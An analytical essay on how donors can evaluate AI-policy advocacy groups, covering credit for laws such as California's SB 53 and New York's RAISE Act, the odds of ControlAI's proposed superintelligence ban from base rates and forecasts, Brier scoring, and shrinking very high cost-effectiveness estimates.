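Process tracing can strengthen the later steps of a contribution analysis. Befani and Mayne combine the two methods in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* to increase confidence that a programme had an effect, but they don't try to measure the size of the effect. A donor therefore can't use a finding that a group "probably contributed" to a law to credit the group with 100% of the law's value in a cost-effectiveness estimate.

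### New York, the Senate and the proposed federal ban

New York's RAISE Act, which Encode also supported, is similar to California's SB 53. The evidence about its origins is clearest for the politicians involved. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the legislature, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The changes also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. SB 53's supporters may therefore be partly responsible both for making the RAISE Act easier to sign and for weakening it.

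New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it will require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Registration opened in November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

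Advocacy groups also helped defend the states' power to pass such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version. PauseAI US had organised letters against the ban, and Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had campaigned against it. But so had many people with more influence, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated a five-year compromise, withdrew her support the day before the vote because she thought it left children and artists unprotected.

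The 99 votes are a poor guide to how close the contest was. If all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus opposed the ban, they needed only four Republicans to remove it. Many of the other 48 Republicans who voted to remove it may have done so because they knew the ban had already lost. A group that persuaded one of the first four would deserve far more credit than one that persuaded any of the 48. Donors should ask which senators a group contacted, and when.

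The dispute continued after the victory, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Even so, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and New York was preparing to enforce its own in November 2026.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. ControlAI had given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, so it could have influenced the bill. But years of public warnings from scientists could also explain why two left-wing critics of large technology companies proposed it. Evidence that ControlAI had discussed a draft with either office would help distinguish between these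 explanations. ControlAI's role is much clearer in the British bill that Alex Sobel introduced the same month, because ControlAI drafted it.

| Measure | Advocacy groups known to have taken part | Main doubt about their credit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Encode, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action | How much the failed bill helped SB 53 | Vetoed in 2024 |
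| California SB 53 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | The governor's own experts recommended similar rules | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Encode, among others | The governor reshaped it along the lines of SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal ban on state AI laws | PauseAI US, Encode, ARI and many others | Governors, attorneys general and senators also opposed it | Removed by the Senate in 2025 |
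| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No documented role in drafting it | The sponsors had their own reasons | Introduced, not passed |

### Judging the advocates

Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should spend less effort evaluating campaigns and more evaluating the organisations that run them. They think an organisation's most important quality is its ability to notice political changes and adapt. A plan with neat intermediate goals can reassure a funder but may be useless after the next election. Tactics also lose their effect. Flooding Congress with phone calls once worked, they write, but became nearly useless when everybody did it.

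Teles and Schmitt recommend funding a range of organisations and strategies, then judging the whole collection over the longest practical period. Like hits-based giving, this means accepting many failures, and it makes a funder less likely to mistake one lucky win for skill. They would also credit a group for benefits that appear elsewhere. For example, an organisation that trains young advocates and keeps losing them to more prominent groups may be doing valuable work.

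Adaptability matters, but it is easier to notice in a group that went on to win than in one that didn't. After the veto of SB 1047, Encode backed a narrower bill that the governor was willing to sign. The Center for AI Policy also adapted, rewriting its model bill to attract Republicans, but it ran out of money soon afterwards. Donors can reduce their bias toward winners by asking every group for a plan it abandoned, and why and when it did so, then checking whether the decision made sense at the time.

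Judging an organisation also requires access that few donors have. Teles and Schmitt want evaluators who are close to the political process and know whom policymakers trust. They acknowledge that such people may judge rivals too harshly and friends too generously. In AI policy, several funders may consult the same few insiders, as they seem to have done with the Center for AI Policy. *Assessing Advocacy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, offers a partial remedy by listing nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing, that funders can check alongside expert opinion.

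Teles and Schmitt point out that a cause can lie dormant for decades before conditions improve, and that somebody has to keep it going in the meantime. But if donors are patient for this reason, a group that achieves nothing can always say that its moment hasn't come. A donor could agree with the group beforehand on what it should do when an opportunity appears, such as having a draft bill ready within a week. If the group isn't ready when the opportunity comes, it can't reasonably blame bad luck.

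### How long a victory lasts

The value of a law also depends on whether it survives and whether a similar one would have passed later. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied both questions using more than 800 state policies decided by close US referendums since 1900. He compared policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed. When a vote is that close, the outcome is mostly chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

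A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Many of the failed policies passed later, in the first few years or decades, but after that the gap changed little. Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. Charities had often assumed that a policy victory brings a law forward by about five years. His results suggest that this estimate is far too low for a typical policy.

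In the invented example, a law is worth $10 billion over twenty years, and a $1 million campaign raised its chance of passing by two percentage points. If winning makes the law 40 percentage points more likely to be in force in each of those years, a win is worth $4 billion, and each dollar spent produces $80 of expected value. That is eight times the $10 estimated by a donor who assumes the same law would otherwise have passed a year later.

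AI laws may be less persistent than the average referendum policy. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when they attracted more interest after the vote, and interest in AI is growing. In a smaller set of cases from Congress, failed policies often passed later in a weaker form, much as SB 1047 did in California. New technology can also make a law irrelevant while it is still in force, which is a common worry about computation thresholds like the one in the RAISE Act.

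The Climate Change Act has lasted well so far. The Institute for Government's *Making Policy Stick* (2016) credits the Act's targets and institutions with a 20% cut in UK carbon emissions, though the recession and the decline of coal also reduced emissions. But the political agreement that produced the Act has broken down. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it if they won a majority (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). Repeal wouldn't erase the benefits the Act had already produced, but it would reduce the total that Friends of the Earth could claim to have helped bring about.

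A stronger law could replace New York's RAISE Act. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would require independent audits and might limit the computing power that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If it passes, the original Act's main value may be that it created an office that can enforce stronger rules.

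## How likely is success, and where can the number come from?

Even a law that would last for decades is worth little to a donor if the campaign for it has almost no chance. In a footnote to its plan, ControlAI lists six barriers that its authors considered before putting the chance of an international ban on superintelligence at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
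2. Its practical estimates, such as the number of advertising views per dollar, turn out no worse than the low end of the range.
3. Its approach works at about $50 million a year, and donors keep paying that much if a ban takes longer than a year.
4. Extinction risk becomes one of the ten most prominent issues in the US and two or three other major countries.
5. The governments promoting a ban understand the danger well enough that confused public debate doesn't lead them to ineffective measures.
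6. An international ban follows. Either the major powers, including the US and China, decide that joining serves their interests, or the countries that do join are strong enough to deter everyone else from building superintelligence.

ControlAI doesn't give a probability for any single barrier, and says it produced the totals mostly by gut feeling. Two of the three authors guessed the totals separately, and both arrived at figures near 10% and 30%. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they work for the same organisation and have seen the same results. One of them began by giving each barrier a probability, but worried that long lists of steps push estimates down artificially and went back to gut feeling. Trying the step-by-step method still lowered that author's answer a little.

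### Multiplying the barriers

If all six barriers are equally hard, the chance of passing them all is the chance of passing one, multiplied by itself six times.

| Chance of passing each barrier | Chance of passing all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 68% | 10% |
| 82% | 30% |
| 90% | 53% |

Few people could explain why barriers like these should each get 82% rather than 68%, but using the higher figure triples the total. Lowering the figure from 68% to 50% cuts the total to less than a sixth.

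The barriers probably aren't equally hard. The first three mostly concern ControlAI's own management, advertising and fundraising. If the campaign has an 85% chance of passing each of these, it passes all three 61% of the time, and a 10% overall chance of success then requires about 55% for each of the last three. That means that once the campaign passes the first five barriers, the odds are better than even that the world's major powers agree to a ban or that a coalition can impose one. A donor who gives the last three barriers 40%, 50% and 10% gets an overall chance of 1.2%.

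These probabilities have to be conditional. The number for the fourth barrier should be the chance of passing it given that the campaign has passed the first three, which may be quite different from the chance as it looks today. Suppose there is an even chance that politicians and the public turn out to be receptive. If they are, the campaign passes each barrier 90% of the time, and if they aren't, 46% of the time. At the start, the campaign has a 68% chance of passing any given barrier, but its chance of passing all six is 27%, not the 10% you would get by multiplying six 68% chances together. If the campaign passes the first three, politicians and the public are probably receptive, and its chance of passing the fourth rises to 85%.

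Dependence between the barriers can also lower the chance of success. If superintelligence becomes a top-ten issue in an American election, parties and companies will have more reason to fight over it, so passing the fourth barrier could make the fifth harder.

The author who gave up on the calculation had good reason to be wary, because splitting a plan into more steps can make it look hopeless. Twelve steps at 68% each give a total of 1%. Someone who splits each of the six barriers in two should give each half about 82% to keep the total the same, but this is easy to forget.

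A list of necessary steps also tends to leave out other ways of succeeding. The sixth barrier already includes two ways to pass it. If there is a 30% chance that the US and China both join, and otherwise a 20% chance that a coalition can deter the holdouts, the chance of passing it is 44%. The fourth barrier might not be necessary, since governments banned nuclear weapons from the seabed in 1971 even though this was presumably not a top-ten issue in any country.

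### The argument over forecasting records

The plan's original title was "$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI". When ControlAI posted it on an online forum, one reader thought the group was enormously overestimating its chances. The reader asked whether ControlAI had a forecasting record that would justify trusting the number, and suggested it start building one if not. Another complained that the plan didn't explain why the larger budget would bring a 30% chance of success rather than 3% or 0.3%.

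Others defended ControlAI. One argued that demanding a forecasting record from people with ambitious plans mostly protects the status quo. This defender said that doing well on prediction markets may have nothing to do with running a non-profit, and that hardly anyone outside a small community cares about it. They added that a good record would be easy to fake, for example by opening several accounts and showing only the luckiest. Another defender pointed out that people on the forum use gut-feeling probabilities all the time to express how confident they are.

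The first reader replied that a few annual reports would be enough, if the group's forecasts of costs and results in them had usually come true, and that the request had nothing to do with prediction markets. ControlAI then changed the title to "Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget", and the reader who had complained about the missing explanation withdrew their vote against the post.

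The request for annual forecasts seems fair. Any group, including an outsider, can start with its plans for the next six months, and it doesn't need to be good at predicting elections or wars. But a new group has no record yet, and a good record of forecasting its hiring and mailing lists would be little help in estimating whether China will sign a treaty. A donor needs numbers from outside the group for that estimate.

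### How often countries agree to bans

One outside source for the number is a base rate, meaning how often comparable efforts have succeeded. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Of the 41 with known results, they judge that 25 were wholly or mostly successful, 4 had some success, 6 worked for a while and then lapsed or collapsed, and 6 failed.

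The 61% success rate is the wrong number for a campaign that doesn't yet have a treaty, because it is closer to the chance that a ban works once countries have agreed to it. Nearly everything on the list is an agreement that states adopted or a restraint they practised. The list includes a ban on submarines that was never ratified, but few other proposals that never took effect. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control "the exception rather than the rule".

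Advocates' favourite precedents are even more selectively chosen. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. All four are among the best-known successes of international cooperation, so a donor can't use them to estimate how often such efforts fail.

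A closer comparison is with bans that the US, Russia and China have all joined and that prohibit developing a whole class of weapons. Scharre and Lamberth list two, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. That is about one every 40 years in the 81 years since 1945. At that rate, the chance of another ban, covering any class of weapon, is about 12% in any five-year period. The chance for one particular technology should be lower unless it is much more alarming than the rest, which is what ControlAI believes.

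The recent trend in arms control is also bad. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Countries made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, so one of Scharre and Lamberth's 25 successes has since lapsed.

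A ban on superintelligence would need verification more than most treaties do, because a single secret project could defeat it. In its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the ban might have to last for decades. Wan and colleagues think countries accept inspections only when they trust each other somewhat and feel highly vulnerable.

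Scharre and Lamberth find that a weapon's military value matters most to whether states will give it up. States rarely give up something that provides a decisive advantage, and superintelligence might provide the greatest advantage of all. But agreements are easier when few countries have to take part, and few countries can build the most advanced AI. Leaders who were convinced that superintelligence would kill its owners as well as their enemies would see no military value in it. So the estimate depends heavily on how many leaders advocates can convince, which can't be worked out from history.

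### Campaigns that won treaties

Non-profits have sometimes won international bans quickly. In 1991 an American veterans' foundation and a German aid organisation agreed to campaign against landmines. Only 14 countries supported a ban at a UN conference in 1995, but 122 signed one in 1997. Many of the same groups then turned to cluster munitions. Governments began talks outside the UN forum in 2007, and 94 countries signed a treaty the following year. Wan and colleagues credit the process, in which the countries agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline and allowed votes, so no single state had a veto.

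The US, Russia and China signed neither treaty. The landmine ban still did a lot of good. According to Scharre and Lamberth, countries have removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines since it was signed. But a ban on superintelligence that left out the US and China would leave out the countries most likely to build it. Such a ban could work only if the coalition were strong enough to deter them, which is the second route in ControlAI's sixth barrier.

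The closest comparable campaign on AI has moved much more slowly. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-profits founded in 2013, wants a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets. *Stop Killer Robots' 2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls (2023)* criticised the UN forum responsible for still being far from negotiating anything. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate from the forum's draft text. By August 2026 there were more than 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and a conference that November was due to consider the next step. After 13 years, the campaign had built substantial support for starting talks, though on a much narrower subject than superintelligence.

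*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI (2026)* describes current efforts towards a general AI agreement as "still in very early stages". Judging from history alone, a donor could reasonably put the chance of an effective ban within five years at a few per cent, or below one per cent. There are too few comparable cases to be more precise.

### What forecasters say

Forecasting sites can reflect recent events that a base rate misses. In Manifold's play-money market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, people bet on an enforced halt to work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. The market's conditions are very close to ControlAI's sixth barrier. Either the US, China, the EU and the UK must all adopt the halt, or a coalition must commit to enforcing it against countries that refuse. In March 2026,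 the market probability of this happening by the end of 2033 was 23%.

In June 2026, Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, gave a 5% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. *Metaculus' Forecasting AI Futures* includes a question with a less demanding condition, whether both countries will be party to any treaty that controls or monitors AI development.

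| Event | Deadline | Probability | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international halt to frontier AGI (Manifold) | End of 2033 | 23% | 9 | March 2026 |
| US–China treaty limiting AGI (Metaculus) | Before 2030 | 5% | 29 | June 2026 |
| US and China party to any treaty that controls or monitors AI development (Metaculus) | Before 2030 | 16% | 140 | August 2025 |
| Same question (Metaculus) | Before 2035 | 25% | 140 | August 2025 |

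The 23% is probably too high. A group of 140 forecasters gave only a slightly higher chance to a much weaker treaty with an extra year to happen. The market had only nine traders, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong may have to wait until 2034 to collect their play money. The 5% is a better starting point, though it comes from only 29 people. Small groups' forecasts can be far apart. On a question almost identical to the one with 140 forecasters, two people gave 26% by 2030.

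Expert forecasts provide another check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If that forecast is right, a 10% chance of a worldwide ban within a few years looks optimistic, because a ban would be a far larger step.

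The same survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Many people would call that a restriction on safety grounds, but it didn't count under the survey's wording because Anthropic had already released the models.

Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, surveyed about 360 people for the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026. More than 80% expected the world's AI rules in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. Respondents thought an agreement between the US and China was the most likely route to a binding global agreement. 44% expected protests against AI to make the rules more coherent, while 35% expected little effect. More than 70% thought a serious accident would make the rules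 more coherent. Brandt and Segal didn't ask for the probability of a ban, and most respondents lived in North America, so the survey is better evidence of which routes experts take seriously than of how likely a ban is.

Donors can now also get a forecast from an AI system. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecast that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, such systems beat the general public but not the best human forecasters. They are a cheap way to check an estimate, particularly if the donor words the question in several ways and sees how much the answer changes.

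### A ban happening and a group causing it

All these forecasts give the chance of a ban, so a donor still has to subtract the chance that a ban would happen without their money. If the chance would be 8% without ControlAI's campaign and 10% with it, the campaign adds two percentage points, and each point costs five times as much as it would if the campaign were responsible for the whole 10%.

The list of barriers doesn't show this difference. The first three are about ControlAI, but the last three could all happen without it, for instance after a frightening accident. In the following invented example, a well-run campaign makes extinction risk more prominent and keeps the debate clearer, but doesn't affect what the major powers do afterwards.

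| | If ControlAI passes the first three barriers | If it doesn't, or never gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk becomes a top-ten issue | 50% | 35% |
| Governments stay focused on it | 50% | 40% |
| An effective international ban follows | 40% | 40% |
| All three | 10% | 5.6% |

If ControlAI has a 61% chance of passing the first three barriers, its chance of passing all six is 6.1%. But a ban is possible even if the campaign fails, so the total chance of a ban is 8.3% with the money and 5.6% without it. The money therefore raises the chance of a ban by 2.7 percentage points, less than half the 6.1% found by multiplying the chances of passing each barrier.

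Forecasters can try to estimate this difference by answering the same question twice, once assuming that something happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Metaculus once asked for the chance of a US–China AI treaty with and without a US ban or forced sale of TikTok. The last figures, from 11 forecasters, were 1% with a ban or sale and 5% without one.

Even if that gap is real, a TikTok ban could be a sign of bad relations between the two countries rather than something that would itself prevent a treaty. A pair of questions about ControlAI would have the opposite problem, because in worlds where the group raises $50 million a year, more people probably already worry about superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would then be more likely even if ControlAI wasted the money. A donor could reduce this bias by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether ControlAI gets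 the money.

### Forecasts a donor could ask for

Whether a ban happens will barely test ControlAI's 10% estimate. If there is no ban, someone who said 1% will look only slightly more accurate than someone who said 10%, since both expected no ban. Intermediate results are much more informative because there are more of them and they come sooner.

Crowds of forecasters are good at predicting specific events in the near future but struggle with the large questions policymakers care about, as Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) explains. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) broke such questions into smaller ones. To learn how technological tension between the US and China would develop, they asked about things that anyone could check later, such as the amount of trade between the two countries and the size of the US Defense Department's AI grants.

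ControlAI's plan already contains some predictions of this kind, but they are about outputs, namely its mailing list and advertising views. The plan gives no numbers or dates for the results ControlAI hopes to see in Congress, such as hearings and public statements about extinction risk.

ControlAI could easily supply some forecasts. It counts how often lawmakers it has briefed later mention extinction risk or preventing superintelligence in public, and the count had reached 21 in the UK by April 2026. A donor could ask how likely the count is to pass 40, 60 and 100 by a certain date. Asking about several thresholds makes it harder for a group to look good by choosing an easy target. For the fourth barrier, ControlAI could forecast where AI will rank when pollsters ask voters about the country's most important problems. For the sixth, it could forecast whether the US and China will hold official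 talks about limiting superintelligence by the end of 2028.

The Brier score is the usual way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. In this invented example, an advocacy group and an outsider forecast the same three events.

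| Event | Did it happen? | Group's forecast | Squared error | Outsider's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 UK lawmakers mention extinction risk in public by June 2027 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| A US Senate committee holds a hearing on banning superintelligence by December 2027 | No | 70% | 0.49 | 30% | 0.09 |
| A G7 leader endorses a ban by December 2027 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.0004 |
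| **Brier score** | | | **0.18** | | **0.08** |

The outsider did better, mainly because the group was too confident about the Senate hearing. But three forecasts are too few to judge the group fairly. Even if its probabilities had been exactly right, its expected score would have been about 0.15, so 0.18 could easily be bad luck. Twenty forecasts would reveal more. If a group says 80% each time and is right to, the chance that ten or fewer of the events happen is well under 1%, as long as the events don't all depend on the same thing.

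A group's Brier score means little unless it is compared with an outsider's score on the same events, because a group can score very well by predicting things that everybody knows will happen. Donors and the group should also agree on the exact wording of each forecast beforehand and name someone outside the group to decide what happened. Otherwise they may disagree later about whether, for example, a junior minister's informal remark was an endorsement.

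Scoring gives groups a reason to be honest, because their best strategy is to state the probability they believe. A group that exaggerates to win a grant will usually score worse, but only after the money has arrived. Donors could therefore pay in stages and give the later payments to groups whose forecasts were realistic, even if the results were disappointing. For example, if a group gave its hardest goal a 10% chance and missed it, donors would have no reason to trust the group less.

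## How far should a very high estimate be marked down?

An honest forecaster can still be badly wrong about something as unusual as a worldwide ban on superintelligence. A donor who multiplies such a forecast by billions of lives gets an enormous but very rough estimate. Statisticians often adjust rough estimates by shrinkage, which means moving an estimate towards what one believed before seeing it. A less reliable estimate should move further.

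Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for shrinking charity estimates in its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was answering donors who admit that their estimates are rough but take them at face value, saying they are as likely to be too low as too high. Some of these donors argued that groups working to prevent human extinction must be the best choice at "any imaginable probability of success".

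Karnofsky compares this to choosing a restaurant. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, handled the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

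He also worried that if donors simply fund whichever charity has the highest estimate, charities have no incentive to publish details that might lower their own.

### The arithmetic of shrinkage

Say a donor believes that the true values of different groups follow a bell curve with mean m and variance t². An estimate x of one group's value v contains an error, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance s². The most probable value of v is the one that makes this sum smallest:

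> (v − m)²/t² + (x − v)²/s²

The left-hand term is large if v would be unusual among such groups, and the right-hand term is large if v is far from the estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives (v − m)/t² = (x − v)/s², and solving for v gives the corrected value:

> v = (t²x + s²m)/(t² + s²)

The marked-down estimate is an average of the original estimate and the donor's earlier belief, or "prior", weighted by how precise each is. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked through the mathematics for Karnofsky's post.

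Charities can differ by factors of ten or more, so it makes sense to measure their cost-effectiveness in powers of ten. A benchmark charity scores 0, one ten times better scores 1, and one 100 times better scores 2. For example, an advocacy group might claim to be 100 times better than the benchmark. If the donor's prior has a mean of 0 and a spread (t) of 0.5, the donor expects about two-thirds of groups to be within a factor of three of the benchmark. If the estimate has a typical error (s) of 1, or a factor of ten, the corrected score is 0.25 × 2 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4, which makes the group about 2.5 times better than the benchmark.

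| Typical error of the estimate | In powers of ten | Corrected value of a claim of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A factor of about 3 | 0.5 | 10 |
| A factor of about 1.8 | 0.25 | 40 |

If the error were half as large, the same claim would give a marked-down estimate four times as high. Halving the error would require averaging four independent estimates, the original and three more. A donor with this prior should expect the new estimates to be much lower than the original. The chance that the three would average 100 or higher is only about 1 in 70.

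The 2.5 is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. The average is about 4.3 because a few of the possible values are very high, and a donor who cares about expected value should use the average. Before hearing any claim, the donor would have expected 1.9 from the average group. A claim of 100 should therefore slightly more than double what the donor expects from the group making it.

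Shrinkage can also reverse a ranking. If another group claims to be only five times better than the benchmark, but has good enough evidence to cut the typical error to 0.1, its corrected value is 4.7, which is higher than the corrected value of the group that claimed 100.

### Why the best-looking group disappoints

The problem gets worse when a donor compares many groups and picks the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. An option is more likely to come first if its value has been overestimated.

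If ten groups are all exactly as good as the benchmark and the typical error is again a factor of ten, a donor might see estimates of 35, 10, 4.5, 2.4, 1.3, 0.75, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.03 times the benchmark. If the donor funds the group estimated at 35, the money does only as much good as it would at the benchmark. The prior used above shrinks the 35 to about 2, which is much closer to the true value of 1.

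The exaggeration grows with the number of groups compared. Michael Dickens reviewed 28 organisations in 2024. If that many equally good groups had estimates this noisy, the best-looking one would typically appear about 100 times better than the benchmark.

The winning option's estimate is less inflated when the options really differ in value. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) gives figures for three options. If they are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 times the typical error. If their true values are one typical error apart, the excess is 0.54 times that error, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three errors apart, the excess is only 0.07. The original paper had put the excess at 0.22 for options one error apart, so the excess shrinks more slowly than first thought as the differences between options grow.

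The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the mistake is expecting too much from the option that looks best. Choosing that option isn't necessarily a bad decision. If every estimate is equally noisy and the donor has the same prior for every group, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged, so it may do little to help a donor choose between two advocacy groups with similar evidence.

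Marking down estimates matters much more when some are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a donor choosing among 15 well-studied and 15 speculative projects. Both kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate. Multiplying the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2 did better still.

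These results depend on both kinds of project having the same spread of true values. If the true values of speculative projects were also four times as spread out, they would need no extra discount. Supporters of AI advocacy can reasonably argue that this describes their field, where most campaigns may achieve nothing and a few could affect everyone.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when several estimates share an error, such as the same mistaken guess about how much a ban would reduce the risk of extinction, because a shared error doesn't move one group above another in the ranking.

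A donor shouldn't correct for the same problem twice. If the prior is right, shrinking every estimate toward it already accounts for having picked the highest. titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the main measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from one experiment with surprisingly large results. titotal thinks a further correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake, but doubts that GiveWell fully allows for the way it selects charities.

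### Where the prior comes from

Commenting on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord, co-founder of the donor group Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates. But he objected to using a bell curve for problems like extinction risk, even on a scale of powers of ten. Extreme values are very rare in a bell curve. With the prior used so far, only about one group in 30,000 is more than 100 times better than the benchmark, so a donor will dismiss almost any evidence that they have found one.

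Under a fat-tailed prior, extreme values are uncommon but not extremely rare. For example, a donor might believe that every group is at least as good as the benchmark, that one in ten is more than 10 times as good, that one in a hundred is more than 100 times as good, and so on. The table compares the two priors when estimates are typically off by a factor of ten.

| Claimed value | Corrected value, bell-curve prior | Corrected value, fat-tailed prior |
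|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 57 |
| 1 million | 16 | 5,000 |

The choice of prior makes little difference for the claim of 100, but it changes the answer for the claim of a million by a factor of about 300. Donors can't use past charities to decide which prior is right, because hardly any have had measurable effects on that scale. Fat tails in the errors, unlike fat tails in the prior, justify a larger markdown. If an analyst sometimes gets a probability wrong by a factor of a thousand, an extreme estimate is more likely to be one of those mistakes.

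The centre and spread of the prior matter as well as its shape. When BeerAdvocate gave less weight to its imaginary average reviews, little-known beers with a few excellent ratings overtook the mainstream beers at the top of its list. David Barry, another commenter on GiveWell's post, started from an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saved a life for $100, and assumed that this was better than 95% of such charities. The typical charity would then need $4,500 to save a life if 95% of the charities spanned a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but $260 if they spanned a factor of ten.

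ControlAI's campaign shows how much these choices can matter. Its estimated 10% chance of a ban implied a cost of just under $2 per life saved, if a ban would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) cites GiveWell's 2019 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, prevented a child's death for every $3,710. Taken literally, these figures make the campaign about 2,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets. The next table corrects this ratio, assuming a bell-curve prior and a typical error of a factor of ten, which is probably too small for a gut feeling.

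| What the donor believed beforehand | Campaign's corrected value, compared with bed nets |
|---|---|
| Typical campaign equals bed nets; 95% are within a factor of 10 | 4.6 times as good |
| Typical campaign equals bed nets; 95% are within a factor of 100 | 45 times as good |
| Typical campaign equals bed nets; 95% are within a factor of 1,000 | 190 times as good |
| Typical campaign is a hundredth as good as bed nets; 95% are within a factor of 10 of that | A ninth as good |

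The campaign beats bed nets in the first three rows, and would still do so if its estimate were much less reliable, because the corrected value always lies between the prior mean and the claim. It can fall below bed nets only if the donor thinks the typical campaign is worse than bed nets. So a sceptic who points out that the estimate is rough also needs a reason to believe that most advocacy achieves little, such as the disappointing experiments on lobbyists' briefings.

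Many donors apply a flat discount instead. Taking 99% off the campaign's estimate still leaves the campaign 20 times as good as bed nets, more than four times the figure in the top row. Karnofsky objects to such discounts because they don't depend on how weak the estimate is or how far it lies from what the donor previously believed. He also thinks most donors can't reliably quantify either, and he trusts informed intuition more than the formula. He admits that this makes his method harder for others to check.

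A donor can take scepticism too far by rejecting every very high estimate. If 99 groups match the benchmark and one is 100 times better, that one group does just over half of all the good. A rule against funding any group that claims to be more than ten times better would exclude it. An accurate early estimate of what the contraceptive pill would achieve might have looked absurd, and Karnofsky himself later used the pill to argue for hits-based giving. A donor can't learn from famous successes how many equally bold claims came to nothing, but those successes are a good reason to shrink high estimates instead of rejecting them.

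### One chance in 50,000

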